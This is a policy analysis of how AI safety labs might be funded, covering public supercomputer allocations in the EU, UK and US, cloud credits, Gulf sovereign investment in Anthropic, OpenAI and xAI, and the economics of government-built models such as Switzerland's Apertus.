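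The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking buys and runs shared supercomputers for the EU and other participating countries. Start-ups and smaller companies can get requests for up to 50,000 hours approved within four working days (EuroHPC JU's *Fast Lane Access to AI factories*). Scientists who want the largest allocations face a six-month peer review, according to EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories/AI Gigafactories* (2026).

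The conditions are mostly mild. British projects must take place in the UK and aim to benefit it. Users of the EU's machines must acknowledge the help, take part in events and submit a report (EuroHPC JU's *FAQs*). Some large awards come with further conditions. Four start-ups that won 8 million GPU hours on two European machines were expected to release their models for non-commercial use or publish their findings, according to LUMI, one of the two. A safety lab would usually be glad to publish, but perhaps not if it had trained a dangerous model in order to study it.

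### What is running and what is planned

| Programme | Operating | Planned |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Research Resource | Isambard-AI in Bristol (5,448 Nvidia chips) and Dawn in Cambridge (1,024 Intel chips) | At least a 20-fold expansion by 2030, announced in January 2025 |
| US National AI Research Resource | A pilot that shares out time on existing machines and donated services | A permanent operations centre |
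| US Energy Department | Existing laboratory supercomputers, such as Perlmutter | Equinox (10,000 Nvidia chips, due in 2026) and Solstice (100,000) |
| EU AI factories | 12 supercomputers deployed by July 2026, some built before the AI programme | 19 factories in progress, the largest with about 25,000 chips each |
| EU AI gigafactories | None | Up to seven, growing to at least 75,000 or 100,000 chips each |

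The National AI Research Resource began as a pilot in January 2024, and the National Science Foundation later sought an operator for a permanent centre, as GovCIO Media's *NSF Moves to Establish Permanent National AI Research Hub* reports. The grant-listing site Granted AI puts the pilot's total capacity at 3.77 exaFLOPS (3.77 quintillion calculations a second) and says typical awards provide computing time worth $30,000 to $500,000.

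The Energy Department's larger machines are tied to its Genesis Mission, which aims to use AI to double scientific productivity within a decade. The department had selected 297 projects by October 2026 (*Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026). The programme's stated goals are energy, scientific discovery and national security, so an AI safety lab would have to show how its work served one of them. The planned Solstice supercomputer would be by far the programme's largest machine (Argonne National Laboratory, *Argonne expands nation’s AI infrastructure with powerful new supercomputers and public-private partnerships*), but the supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood notes that it is unclear who is paying for it or where it will be located.

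The EU's gigafactories are at an earlier stage. One group of bids closed on December 3, 2026. The other is due on February 4, 2027, because some governments needed more time to settle their budgets (EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026)). EuroHPC expects the sites to start within 18 months of their selection, which probably means the second half of 2028. Most of the public money depends on an EU budget that begins that year.

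Governments will be anchor customers for the gigafactories, buying computing time on them. Under preliminary terms in EuroHPC JU's *AI Gigafactories Info session* (2026), public money would cover at most a third of the equipment cost. The owners will therefore have to sell much of the capacity commercially, leaving only part of each site for publicly supported users.

### Turning hours into dollars

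The value of an allocation is the cost of renting the same computing:

value = chips × hours × rental price per chip-hour

OpenEuroLLM, a project to build open language models for Europe, received more than 10 million GPU hours on four EuroHPC machines (OpenEuroLLM (2025)). That would keep 1,140 chips busy for a year. Renting an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, cost $2.95 an hour in late November, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). The allocation was therefore worth 1,140 × 8,760 × $2.95, or about $29.5 million. The table applies the same price to other allocations:

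| Allocation | GPU hours | Chips kept busy | Rental value |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Gateway, maximum | 10,000 over 3 months | 5 | $30,000 |
| EU Fast Lane, maximum | 50,000 over 3 months | 23 | $148,000 |
| UK Innovator, maximum | 150,000 over 6 months | 34 | $443,000 |
| Largest request on Spain's MareNostrum 5 | 4.6 million over a year or more | About 500 | $13.7 million |
| OpenEuroLLM | 10 million, if used in a year | 1,140 | $29.5 million |

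These values are rough because some of OpenEuroLLM's chips are older than the H100 and would rent for less, and because price measures differ. In October, one index of completed rentals stood at $2.74 an hour while the median advertised price was $3.53 (EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026)). A guaranteed allocation is worth more than its rental price when a lab with cash can't find chips to rent, and SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* lists on-demand H100s as sold out from February to April 2026.

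### Public machines and Colossus 2

Isambard-AI's chips are the same generation as the H100. At $2.95 per chip per hour, the whole machine would cost about $141 million a year to rent. A frontier lab that spends $26 billion a year on research computing spends that much every two days.

The largest private sites are far larger than the public ones. Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Colossus 2 had 946 megawatts of power for its computers in September 2026. If Britain's Isambard-AI draws one kilowatt for each chip and its share of the supporting equipment, it uses about 5.4 megawatts, so Colossus 2 has more than 170 times as much power. Even a 250-megawatt gigafactory, the top of the planned range, would have about a quarter of Colossus 2's current power.

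Solstice is the only announced public machine that could make a significant difference to a frontier lab. SemiAnalysis lists a rental price of $3.68 an hour for Nvidia's B200 chip in April, and EconoTimes gives $9.52 for late November. At those prices, renting 100,000 similar chips would cost between $3.2 billion and $8.3 billion a year, or 12–32% of the lab's research computing. To provide that much computing, the government would have to give the lab the entire machine, but Argonne says it is for the Energy Department's own researchers and their partners.

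Public computing is much more useful for cheaper work. A 100-person lab that studies other companies' models might spend $10 million of its $50 million budget on computing, and the largest MareNostrum 5 allocation would cover that. But a public machine can run only models that their developers release for download. To study Claude or ChatGPT, the lab still needs access from Anthropic or OpenAI.

Free public computing time could meet part of the needs of a lab that trains models below the frontier. At its 2025 rate, MiniMax spent about $189 million a year on research computing. OpenEuroLLM's allocation would have covered about 16% of that, and all of Isambard-AI would have covered about three quarters. The Council of the EU (2025) similarly describes AI factories with up to 25,000 chips as "only capable of developing middle-range AI models".

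The European Commission has a more ambitious project. In June 2026 it chose a consortium called EUROPA to build an open model with more than 400 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training (European Commission's *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026)). The prize is up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's computing for a year, according to Cineca's *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches “Frontier AI grand challenge”*. A model's abilities depend on the computing used for training and experiments as well as on its size, and 2.5% of a public network is little by the standards of frontier developers, though the Commission calls this a frontier model. A new non-profit safety lab could not have led a bid, because only a consortium led by a private company could apply and applicants needed experience of building models with at least 100 billion parameters.

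### Why one long training run fits badly

To train a large model, thousands of chips work on the same calculation and exchange results after every step. They all have to be available at the same time, and one failure can stop the whole run. The lab can restart from its last saved copy, but it still loses time.

A training run that needs 3 million GPU hours would take about a month on 4,000 chips. That would occupy nearly three quarters of Isambard-AI and shut out most other users, so a public host would have trouble justifying it. MareNostrum 5 avoids this by capping each project at 339,000 GPU hours a month, according to a copy of EuroHPC's rules on Granted AI. At that rate the same run would take nearly nine months, and the model might be out of date before it was finished.

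Hours on supercomputers at distant sites can't be combined for one ordinary training run, because the connections between the sites are much too slow. OpenEuroLLM's four supercomputers are in different countries, but the project can still use them for separate jobs, including experiments on small models that guide the design of larger ones.

Denain and Wu found that most research computing goes to work other than final training runs. A lab could do many of its smaller experiments on public machines, but it would need money to rent a private cluster for the final run.

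### What free hours leave unpaid

Staff are the largest remaining cost. At their 2025 rates, MiniMax would spend about $64 million a year on staff and Z.ai about $144 million. A comparable safety lab with free computing would still need that much cash, plus money for offices and data. For a small project, staff can cost more than the computing is worth. Two researchers, each paid $500,000 a year, would cost a total of $500,000 for six months, whereas the largest Innovator allocation was worth $443,000.

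Moving between machines adds engineering work. Software written for Isambard-AI's Nvidia chips may need substantial changes to run well on Dawn's Intel chips. In the US, reviewers can approve a project but assign it to a different machine if the requested one is full, according to the NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

Security is another expense. A lab that trains a model with dangerous abilities has to protect the model from theft, but it doesn't control a shared machine's building, network or administrator accounts. The lab may have to pay for extra protection or do its most sensitive work elsewhere.

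### Would subsidised computing make AI safer?

If a government gave free computing to the most safety-minded of several competing developers, one might expect AI to become safer. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, built an economic model in which this often fails. Each developer buys computing and divides it between performance and safety, which depend on that choice as follows:

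performance: p = B × X_p^β

safety: s = A × X_s^α / p^θ

X_p and X_s are the amounts of computing used for performance and safety. A and B measure how productive that computing is, and α and β measure how quickly the results grow as computing increases. θ measures how much harder a system becomes to make safe as its performance improves. A developer's chance of winning the race is its share of all developers' performance, and its chance of avoiding a disaster is s/(1 + s). A disaster harms every developer, and nobody gets the reward for winning.

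Suppose α and β are both ½, θ is 2, and a developer has an 80% chance of avoiding a disaster. If it doubles its computing for both performance and safety, performance rises by 41%, but the chance of avoiding a disaster falls to 74% because the extra safety work doesn't fully offset the system's greater danger. For identical developers, Jensen and colleagues find that cheaper computing reduces safety whenever θ is greater than α/β.

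A subsidy for one developer puts its rivals behind, and they may move computing from safety to performance to catch up. If any developer can cause the disaster, this loss of safety can outweigh the extra safety from the subsidy. When the more careful developer is careful because it expects a disaster to do more harm, it is often better to subsidise the less careful one. With a secure lead, the less careful developer can do more safety work, and its careful rival won't give up as much safety to catch up.

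A subsidy still works if it is large enough to make competition practically impossible for rivals, because the favoured developer can then spend freely on safety. Subsidising the safety-minded developer also works if it thinks safety is much harder to achieve than its rival thinks it is, provided that only the winner can cause a disaster.

The model is simple. It assumes that computing is the only input, that developers choose once and at the same time, that each knows the others' situation, that nobody can leave the race, and that performance has no value except for winning. Jensen and colleagues checked their claims numerically for many combinations of values but did not prove them. Whether cheaper computing helps also depends on θ, which nobody has measured for frontier AI.

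The result is a good reason to be wary of moderate subsidies to a lab that competes at the frontier. In most of the model's illustrations the favoured developer pays half price, which for a frontier lab would mean a subsidy of about $13 billion a year. Existing public programmes are far too small to have that effect, or to put rivals out of the race. Even if the government required the lab to use free computing only for safety, the lab could move its own chips to improving performance. The warning doesn't apply to a lab that only studies other companies' models, because it isn't in the race.

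### Control of the machine

Most allocations last between three months and a year, so a lab that depends on a public machine has to keep reapplying to its host. The host can change its priorities between applications or reassign the machine to more urgent work. A lab with cash could then move to another supplier, but a lab with unused GPU hours can't spend them anywhere else.

Hosts also learn about a lab's work through its applications and reports. The gigafactories' preliminary terms add security screening of users and a public body to oversee each site. Some such checks are sensible when a machine can train powerful models. But a lab whose findings embarrassed the government might worry about its next application. In the US, one presidential order could also close the lab's accounts at every federal site, as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon showed.

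### Credits from cloud companies

Donated cloud credits give a lab more freedom to choose its chips and start when it is ready. According to the UK government, Amazon Web Services (AWS) offered the Alignment Project up to £5 million of credits, separate from the project's cash grants. The full amount is about $6.7 million, enough for 2.3 million H100 hours at the price used here, though AWS may charge more. Divided equally among the 60 funded projects, it would be about £83,000 each.

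The American pilot also relies on donors. Voltage Park's *5 Ways the NAIRR Pilot is Expanding Access to AI Research Resources* describes the cloud company's gift of one million H100 hours, worth about $3 million. Microsoft committed $20 million of credits, according to Granted AI. But by September 2025, the pilot listed offers from AWS, Google Cloud and Nvidia's cloud service as "On Pause" (NAIRR Pilot (2025)), so new projects that needed those services had to find computing time elsewhere.

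Anthropic and OpenAI were among the companies still providing access to models through the pilot. This access helps with work that public supercomputers can't do, but a lab that used it to look for faults in Claude or ChatGPT would depend on the company it was investigating.

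## Could foreign governments and Gulf funds pay for frontier labs?

Public supercomputers can cover only a few days of a frontier lab's research computing, but some foreign states have enough money to pay for years of it. MGX, an investment firm that Abu Dhabi launched in 2024, co-led a $30 billion funding round for Anthropic and a $122 billion round for OpenAI in early 2026. But these states buy shares, data centres and the use of AI models. None of their main deals with frontier developers pays for research, so none would count as non-product revenue.

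### Four kinds of deal

Headlines about states and AI labs often combine sums that mean very different things for the lab.

A sovereign fund, which invests a state's money, may buy equity in a lab. Buying new shares gives the lab cash, though this isn't revenue. The lab gets no money if the fund buys from another shareholder, as a UAE investment firm did when it bought Anthropic shares from the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

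A state may instead buy a national licence that lets its ministries, companies or citizens use a lab's models, which is a product sale. If the state helps build a data centre, its money goes to builders and chip makers, and the lab usually has to pay for the computing it uses. Only payment for research gives the lab revenue that doesn't come from selling a product.

| Deal | Kind | What the parties announced | Progress | What the state received |
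|---|---|---|---|---|
| MGX and Anthropic | Equity | Part of rounds worth $30 billion and $65 billion, then more shares at the public offering | Completed | Shares |
| Qatar Investment Authority and Anthropic | Equity | Part of three rounds since September 2025 | Completed | Shares |
| Humain (Saudi Arabia) and xAI | Equity | An investment of unstated size | Completed | Shares |
| Stargate UAE | Data centre | 1 gigawatt for $30 billion | First 200 megawatts due in 2026 | Access to Nvidia chips |
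| OpenAI and Abu Dhabi | Mostly licences | Four agreements in November 2026 | Newly signed | Use of OpenAI's models |

### MGX and the other funds

Abu Dhabi conceived MGX in 2023, soon after ChatGPT appeared, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi’s $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026). MGX's founding partners were Mubadala, a sovereign fund, and G42, an AI company. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, chairs MGX and controls G42.

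MGX backs three competing labs. Ya Libnan's *UAE’s MGX raises one of the biggest AI funds ever* (2026) lists its investments in xAI in January, Anthropic in February, OpenAI in March and Anthropic again in May. The size of each round is a poor guide to how much MGX invested. Shortly before the February round, Bloomberg's *MGX Said to Near Investment in Anthropic’s $20 Billion Fundraise* (2026) reported that the firm was discussing an investment of hundreds of millions of dollars. Investors had already committed $15 billion of the $65 billion that Anthropic announced in May, according to the announcement published by GIC (2026), one of Singapore's state investors.

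MGX's stake is still substantial. Varghese (2026) reports in *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* that it had an unrealised gain of about $20 billion after Anthropic's first day of trading. CNA's *GIC, one of Anthropic’s largest investors, to stay invested beyond IPO* (2026) puts the company's value that day at just under $1.8 trillion, so MGX must own more than 1.1% of it. The gain belongs to MGX, so Anthropic can't spend it on research.

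MGX also closed a $49 billion fund in July 2026, enough to run a frontier lab without customers for about 20 months. But it had already invested in 14 companies through the fund, and Abu Dhabi had relied on outside investors for the first time (Dina, 2026, *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders*). Those investors will expect a profit.

Qatar's stake is harder to measure because Anthropic (2025) named the Qatar Investment Authority as a significant investor in its $13 billion round in September 2025 but didn't give the authority's share. The authority invested again in February and May 2026, according to Zawya's *Qatar’s QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round*.

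Humain, an AI company backed by Saudi Arabia's sovereign fund, has invested in xAI. Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026) mentions the investment but gives neither its size nor any rights attached to it. In September, the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah reported that Humain wanted to raise an initial $2.5 billion from investors for data centres in the kingdom. A lab might hesitate to rely on a backer that needs to raise money itself.

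### Stargate UAE and OpenAI's national agreements

Through its OpenAI for Countries programme, OpenAI offers governments its services and help with building data centres. The programme's first partnership was Stargate UAE, the first phase of a planned five-gigawatt campus. At one gigawatt, Stargate UAE would have about as much power as xAI's Colossus 2.

The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in OpenAI's American data centre venture in return for Nvidia chips and other American technology, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). So some of the money flows from the UAE to the US. The UAE's rights over the computing are limited because the capacity is reserved for large American cloud companies and other approved providers, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling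 of Phase 1* (2025).

Builders started work on Stargate UAE in 2025. In late October 2026 the first 200 megawatts of capacity was not yet running but was expected by the end of the year (EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*). Iranian attacks in March damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and in April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target. Because of the war, officials are now considering air defences, underground halls and a network of smaller sites for the later phases. G42 says work is going as planned. A lab that trained its models there would depend on the US government's approval, the UAE government's goodwill and the security of the Gulf.

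A lab can get firmer rights than this. In France, the AI developer Mistral is planning a venture of up to three gigawatts with MGX and the state investment bank Bpifrance, and Mistral would get priority access.

OpenAI's newest agreements with Abu Dhabi mainly cover the use of its models. *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes four agreements that Altman signed in November. ADNOC, the state oil company, also agreed to use OpenAI's agents for several years in a deal that includes G42 (Stanciuc, 2026, *ADNOC signs deal with OpenAI and G42 to deploy Frontier AI agents*).

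At the same time, Gulf funds were reportedly discussing a $20 billion to $30 billion investment round for OpenAI (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*). Days later, Al-Ittihad reported that OpenAI had completed an $11 billion financing (*أوبن إيه.آي" تنجز صفقة تمويل بـ11 مليار دولار*, 2026). If this was the same round, it raised much less than the talks suggested. The UAE is now OpenAI's investor, customer and data centre partner, and Sheikh Tahnoon is involved in all three relationships through MGX and G42.

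### Amodei's memo

In 2024 Anthropic turned down Saudi investment because of national security concerns, and its CEO, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that democracies should set the terms on which powerful AI arrives. But in a July 2025 message to staff, which soon leaked, he said the company would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar.

*Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment* (Kurko, 2025) quotes a message in which Amodei estimated that the Middle East had $100 billion or more to invest and wrote that staying at the frontier without it would be "substantially harder". He would have preferred that no lab took the money, but rivals were already taking it, and he called the result a "race to the bottom". No lab would fall behind if all of them refused, but once some accept, a lab that refuses alone is at a disadvantage.

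Amodei admitted that the investment would enrich dictators and said he was "not thrilled about it", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding*.

Amodei's main safeguard was to keep the investments "purely financial". The funds would hold shares in the hope that they rose in value, but would have no power to appoint directors, block decisions or demand access to the technology. He doubted that this would be enough. He worried that the largest sums might come with other demands, and that the prospect of future investment would give a fund "some soft power".

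### Influence without votes

The best argument against Gulf money is that a fund can influence a lab even if it has no votes. Suppose a frontier lab without customers raises $30 billion every year, and one fund supplies a fifth of it. If the fund skipped a round, the lab would have to find $6 billion elsewhere or cut a fifth of its work, and other investors might take the fund's departure as a bad sign. The lab's managers know this before the fund makes any threat, so they may avoid publishing research that would embarrass the fund's owners.

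Anthropic is now much less exposed to this kind of pressure. It expected to keep about $117 billion from its public offering and a simultaneous private share sale, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), and sales cover nearly all its costs. A lab with no products would have to keep going back to its investors for money.

The Intercept's *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI* (2026) accuses Anthropic of a double standard. Anthropic's May 2026 policy paper warned about authoritarian AI, mostly in China, but didn't mention Abu Dhabi, which also restricts speech and jails dissidents. A former G42 engineer told Wired that AI analysed every conversation on ToTok, a messaging app linked to G42, for anything the government found suspicious. The Intercept also found internet records suggesting that staff at MGX and G42 can use Claude.

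The article says the UAE's influence over Anthropic is probably limited. It doesn't show that an investor asked for the omission, and a paper about competition with China could leave out the UAE for ordinary reasons. But soft power would seldom involve a written request, so outsiders couldn't easily tell whether it had caused the omission.

### If Anthropic had refused

Defenders of the investments argue that refusing the money would only leave it to less careful developers. Events since the memo partly support this argument, because MGX kept investing in OpenAI and xAI. A boycott by Anthropic probably wouldn't have stopped Gulf money from reaching frontier labs.

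But Anthropic's acceptance didn't keep the money from its rivals either, since MGX funded all three. The defence therefore depends on whether Anthropic needed the capital to keep up. Anthropic could reasonably believe it did in July 2025, when its revenue was a small fraction of today's. By 2026, so many other investors wanted shares that it could probably have replaced MGX's money. MGX was discussing a few hundred million dollars in February, at most a few percent of the round. A safety lab without revenue would have far fewer alternatives, so taking the money would be easier to justify but also riskier.

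The argument also depends on the lab staying more careful than its rivals after taking the money. If it relaxes its precautions to please the fund, there is less reason to help it keep up.

### What Washington controls

The US government controls much of what Gulf states want from these deals. In May 2025 Trump scrapped the Biden administration's detailed framework for exporting AI chips. Phenomenal World's *Nvidia in the Gulf* (2026) describes the approach he took instead as more "transactional", and Gulf states now get chips through negotiated deals like the one behind Stargate UAE. A foreign state that founded its own frontier safety lab would probably need American chips too, so it would have to stay on good terms with Washington.

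The US government can also stop a lab from serving foreign customers. In June 2026 the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, and the company took both offline, according to Fortune (2026). If a lab relied on national licences, a similar order could cut off most of its income within days.

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States separately reviews deals that would give a foreign investor control of an American company. Since 2018 it can also review smaller stakes in companies that handle critical technology or sensitive personal data. It can review these stakes if the investor gets a board or observer seat, access to non-public technical information, or a say in important decisions about the technology or data. A sovereign fund would therefore risk a review if it asked for the kind of access to secret research that Safe Superintelligence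 gave Nvidia.

Amodei's "purely financial" terms fit these rules well, because a passive stake avoids most of the triggers. But the rules are based on the rights an investor receives, so they don't cover a lab's hope that the same investor will invest again next year.

### Several state backers

Having several backers makes a lab less dependent on any one of them when all of them hold passive equity. Anthropic has taken money from Abu Dhabi, Qatar and two Singaporean state investors, GIC and Temasek. If one left, the others could buy more shares, and they would not have to agree on how the lab should work.

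The protection is weaker if the backers share the same risks. A war in the Gulf could make Abu Dhabi, Qatar and Saudi Arabia keep their money at home in the same year, and a change in American policy could affect all three. Singapore's funds would then be more useful than a third Gulf investor. OpenAI's deals with Abu Dhabi don't spread the risk, because a dispute with Sheikh Tahnoon could end several of them at once.

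Licences and data centres are more likely to bring incompatible demands. Two states that each paid for a large data centre might both want the lab to train its next model at their own site, but an ordinary training run can't use two distant sites at once. One government might want a model that helps its police monitor critics, while another makes its contract conditional on the lab refusing such work. With enough such customers, the lab would spend much of its time on diplomacy and building national versions of its models.

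A rich state that wanted safer AI could avoid most of these problems by paying for research on other companies' models. An endowment of $1.25 billion, about 6% of MGX's paper gain on Anthropic, could pay out 4% a year and cover a 100-person lab's $50 million budget indefinitely, if its investments kept up with rising costs. If the state handed over the whole endowment at the start, without conditions, it could not later pressure the lab by withholding payments.

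## Should a government build frontier models itself?

A government that could pay a private lab $30 billion a year for frontier research could instead hire the researchers and train the models itself. No government is known to have done this. Switzerland's Apertus, one of the best-documented public models, needed about as much computing as a frontier lab uses in five hours. A public lab would have less reason than a company to skimp on safety, but it would give a government direct control of a very capable model.

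### Who owns, hires and stops

A government can set up an agency, as Britain did with its AI Security Institute. It can own a laboratory and pay a contractor to run it, which is how the US Energy Department operates nearly all of its national laboratories. Several countries can share a public body, such as CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Or a government can sign a contract with a private lab.

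| | Agency | State-owned lab run by a contractor | Shared public body | Private lab under contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the model? | The state | Usually the state | The shared body | Usually the lab |
| Who hires staff? | The agency, on civil service terms | The contractor | The shared body, on its own terms | The lab |
| Who chooses the research? | Ministers and officials | The sponsor, often from the contractor's proposals | A council of member states | The lab, within the contract |
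| Who can stop the work? | The minister | The sponsor | The council | The lab, or a government that stops paying |

A government can also stop a private lab's work by regulation, without owning any of it, as when the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026.

A government that contracts with a private lab also relies on whoever controls the lab. Anthropic says that trustees with no financial stake in the company elect most of its board, and that a company owned by its founders has 50.1% of the votes on most other matters.

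### Contractors and public employees

Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, built an economic model of when a government should provide a service itself. The manager of the service can put effort e into cutting costs and effort i into improving quality:

benefit to the public: B = B₀ − b(e) + β(i)

cost of the service: C = C₀ − c(e)

Here c(e) is the money saved, b(e) is the quality lost as a result, and β(i) is the value of any improvements minus their cost. The contract covers a basic service but can't specify these changes in advance.

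A contractor that owns the facility can cut costs without the government's approval. It keeps the whole saving, and the public bears the loss of quality. To be paid for improving quality, the contractor has to bargain with the government, and Hart and colleagues assume the two sides split the gain equally. A public employee needs approval both to cut costs and to improve quality. The employee also gets a smaller share of the gain, because the government can replace the employee and still use part of the idea. The fraction of the gain that depends on keeping the employee is called λ.

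Everyone adds effort until another dollar of it brings them only a dollar in return. In the table, c′, b′ and β′ are the amounts that one more dollar of effort adds to c, b and β:

| | Cost cutting stops when | Quality improvement stops when |
|---|---|---|
| Best for society | c′ − b′ = 1 | β′ = 1 |
| Contractor | c′ = 1 | ½β′ = 1 |
| Public employee | ½λ(c′ − b′) = 1 | ½λβ′ = 1 |

The contractor ignores b′, so it cuts too much. The employee takes the damage into account but does too little of everything.

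A numerical example shows how much the damage matters. Suppose that, in millions of dollars, c(e) is 20√e, β(i) is 20√i and λ is ½. The net gain to society, after subtracting the cost of the effort, is then:

| Quality lost per dollar saved | Best possible | Contractor | Public employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.20 | $164 million | $135 million | $72 million |
| $0.80 | $104 million | $15 million | $46 million |
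| $1.20 | $100 million | −$65 million | $44 million |

With these numbers, the contractor is the better choice as long as the public loses less than about 63 cents in quality for each dollar saved. The bottom row, where the damage exceeds the saving, may be the relevant one for AI safety. Hart and colleagues leave out such cases, though they describe them as easy to analyse.

### Safety as the missing clause

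A contract can require a lab to run 20 named tests before it releases a model, but it can't easily specify how hard the lab must look for hidden aims in the model that the tests don't cover, or how strange a result must be before the lab delays a launch. A lab that does less of this work saves money and time, while most of the harm from an accident would fall on other people.

Anthropic acknowledges both problems in its share filing. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) quotes the company's warning that capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports another warning, that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. Governments would probably have to pay for much of the damage whether or not they owned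 the lab.

Hart and colleagues favour private weapons makers, because a government can write performance requirements for a weapon and because innovation matters so much. But they would keep the armed forces public, since a private owner could hold the country to ransom. A government can dismiss a general it suspects of treason, but it might have to wait for a clear breach of contract before acting against a private army. Frontier AI needs innovation, as weapons design does. But as models become more capable, whoever runs them gains more of the kind of power an army's owner has, which strengthens the case for public control.

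### Where the model doesn't fit

Hart and colleagues' model has one supplier and one customer, so it leaves out competition between AI developers. They argue that competition strengthens the case for private supply when customers can judge quality, as parents can with schools. It helps less with hospitals, because patients often can't tell whether a hospital has skimped on their care. AI customers can judge whether an AI model writes good code, but, like patients, they often can't tell whether the developer has skimped on safety.

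The model also assumes that the contractor works for a fixed price and cares only about money. A lab with a cost-plus contract gains little by cutting costs, and a non-profit safety lab might refuse to cut costs if doing so made its research worse. Contracting for safety research is therefore less risky than the model implies, at least while the lab keeps to its purpose.

A more serious problem is that Hart and colleagues' model assumes officials want what is good for the public. Public ownership protects quality in their model because the owner cares about it. Yet draft papers for OpenAI's Pentagon agreement called for "minimal refusal rates", though both sides have disowned the drafts. An official who wanted that from a supplier could order it from a government lab. Hart and colleagues also consider selfish politicians, and find that a corrupt one tends to privatise too much, while one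 who rewards supporters with jobs keeps too much in-house.

The model also leaves open how to treat state-owned laboratories with private operators. Hart and colleagues count a company with the right to run a facility as its owner for the length of the contract. But an operator whose sponsor must approve each piece of work, as at the Defense Department's research centers, has much less freedom than an owner.

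### What governments have built

Britain's AI Security Institute, with its 100 or more technical staff, gives the government expertise without the cost of training a frontier model.

The US has larger computers and more scientists. The Genesis Mission draws on the Energy Department's 17 national laboratories, and President Trump's November 2025 order creating it called for AI models trained on federal scientific data. This work gives the laboratories experience with AI, but the mission aims to speed up science rather than produce a government-built rival to Claude or ChatGPT.

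Two Swiss public universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, built a general-purpose language model called Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. In *Apertus*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) describe versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens of text from 1,811 languages. Training used up to 4,096 GPUs at once. The project lists three leaders, a core team of 17 people and about 70 other contributors.

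Training a model takes roughly six calculations for each parameter and token. For the larger version of Apertus, that gives:

6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10²⁴ calculations

If each chip performed a third of a quadrillion calculations a second, the run took about 5.3 million GPU hours. At the earlier rate of $2.95 an hour, renting that much computing would cost about $16 million, which a frontier lab spends on research computing in a little over five hours. Experiments and failed runs would add to the Swiss project's cost, as they do for every developer.

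On its *Apertus* page, the Swiss AI Initiative calls the model competitive with the best open models of the same size, which is a much lower standard than the frontier. Apertus 1.5, released in 2026, added reasoning and support for inputs other than text. Ibrahim (2026), in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, reports more than four million downloads in the first year but finds that weaknesses on key tasks still limit Apertus's competitiveness.

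The project has also had to rely on a company for direct feedback from real-world use, which commercial labs get every day. According to Anchisi (2026), in *Apertus partners with Proton's Lumo AI assistant*, the researchers first got this feedback in September 2026, when the Swiss technology company Proton made Apertus 1.5 available in its assistant. A public lab that avoids products has fewer chances to see how its models fail in ordinary use.

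Apertus's openness may be its most useful feature for safety researchers. As Hernández-Cano and colleagues explain, the team released its code, data preparation scripts and copies of the model from different stages of training. Outsiders can therefore investigate when a behaviour first appeared and which data might have caused it.

### Pay, machines and secrecy

Public pay is far below what frontier developers offer. The AI Security Institute has advertised technical jobs at £65,000 to £145,000, or about $87,000 to $194,000. In the US, the limit on basic pay for most civil servants was $195,200 in 2025. OpenAI's stock pay alone came to $2.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If it had 10,000 employees, that rate would be about $1 million per employee per year.

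A government that could afford a frontier lab could afford to match those salaries. Paying 1,000 researchers $1 million each would cost $1 billion a year, about 3% of the lab's budget. Matching them would be politically difficult, because ministers would have to defend paying researchers several times as much as the head of government. A contractor-run laboratory largely avoids this problem, because the contractor sets its employees' pay.

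Hiring is slow too. According to the Office of Personnel Management, the US government took an average of 101 days to fill a job in fiscal 2023. Security clearance can take much longer, as it did for Anthropic.

A government would find computing power harder to get than staff, because existing public supercomputers are small by frontier standards. A new gigawatt site would cost around $30 billion if Stargate UAE is a fair guide, and the government would compete for chips with companies that ordered years ahead. Mills puts Anthropic's computing commitments at $750 billion.

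A government lab could protect its models with military guards and criminal penalties for leaks, but that secrecy would also make the lab harder to hold to account. Few members of Congress knew the purpose of the Manhattan Project when they voted to fund it. A classified lab might also publish less about its dangers than a company selling shares. Anthropic had to describe its risks to investors, and Nolan counts about 94 pages of them in a filing of roughly 300.

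Private ownership doesn't guarantee openness either. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that the White House was working with companies on secret safety measures in August, while lawmakers criticised its "ad-hoc" strategy.

### Taking over an existing lab

A government could nationalise an existing developer instead of starting from nothing. Nolan lists "possible nationalization" among the political risks in Anthropic's filing. Porcaro (2026), in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, thinks the filing may still have missed the danger that the government could take control for much less than the company is worth.

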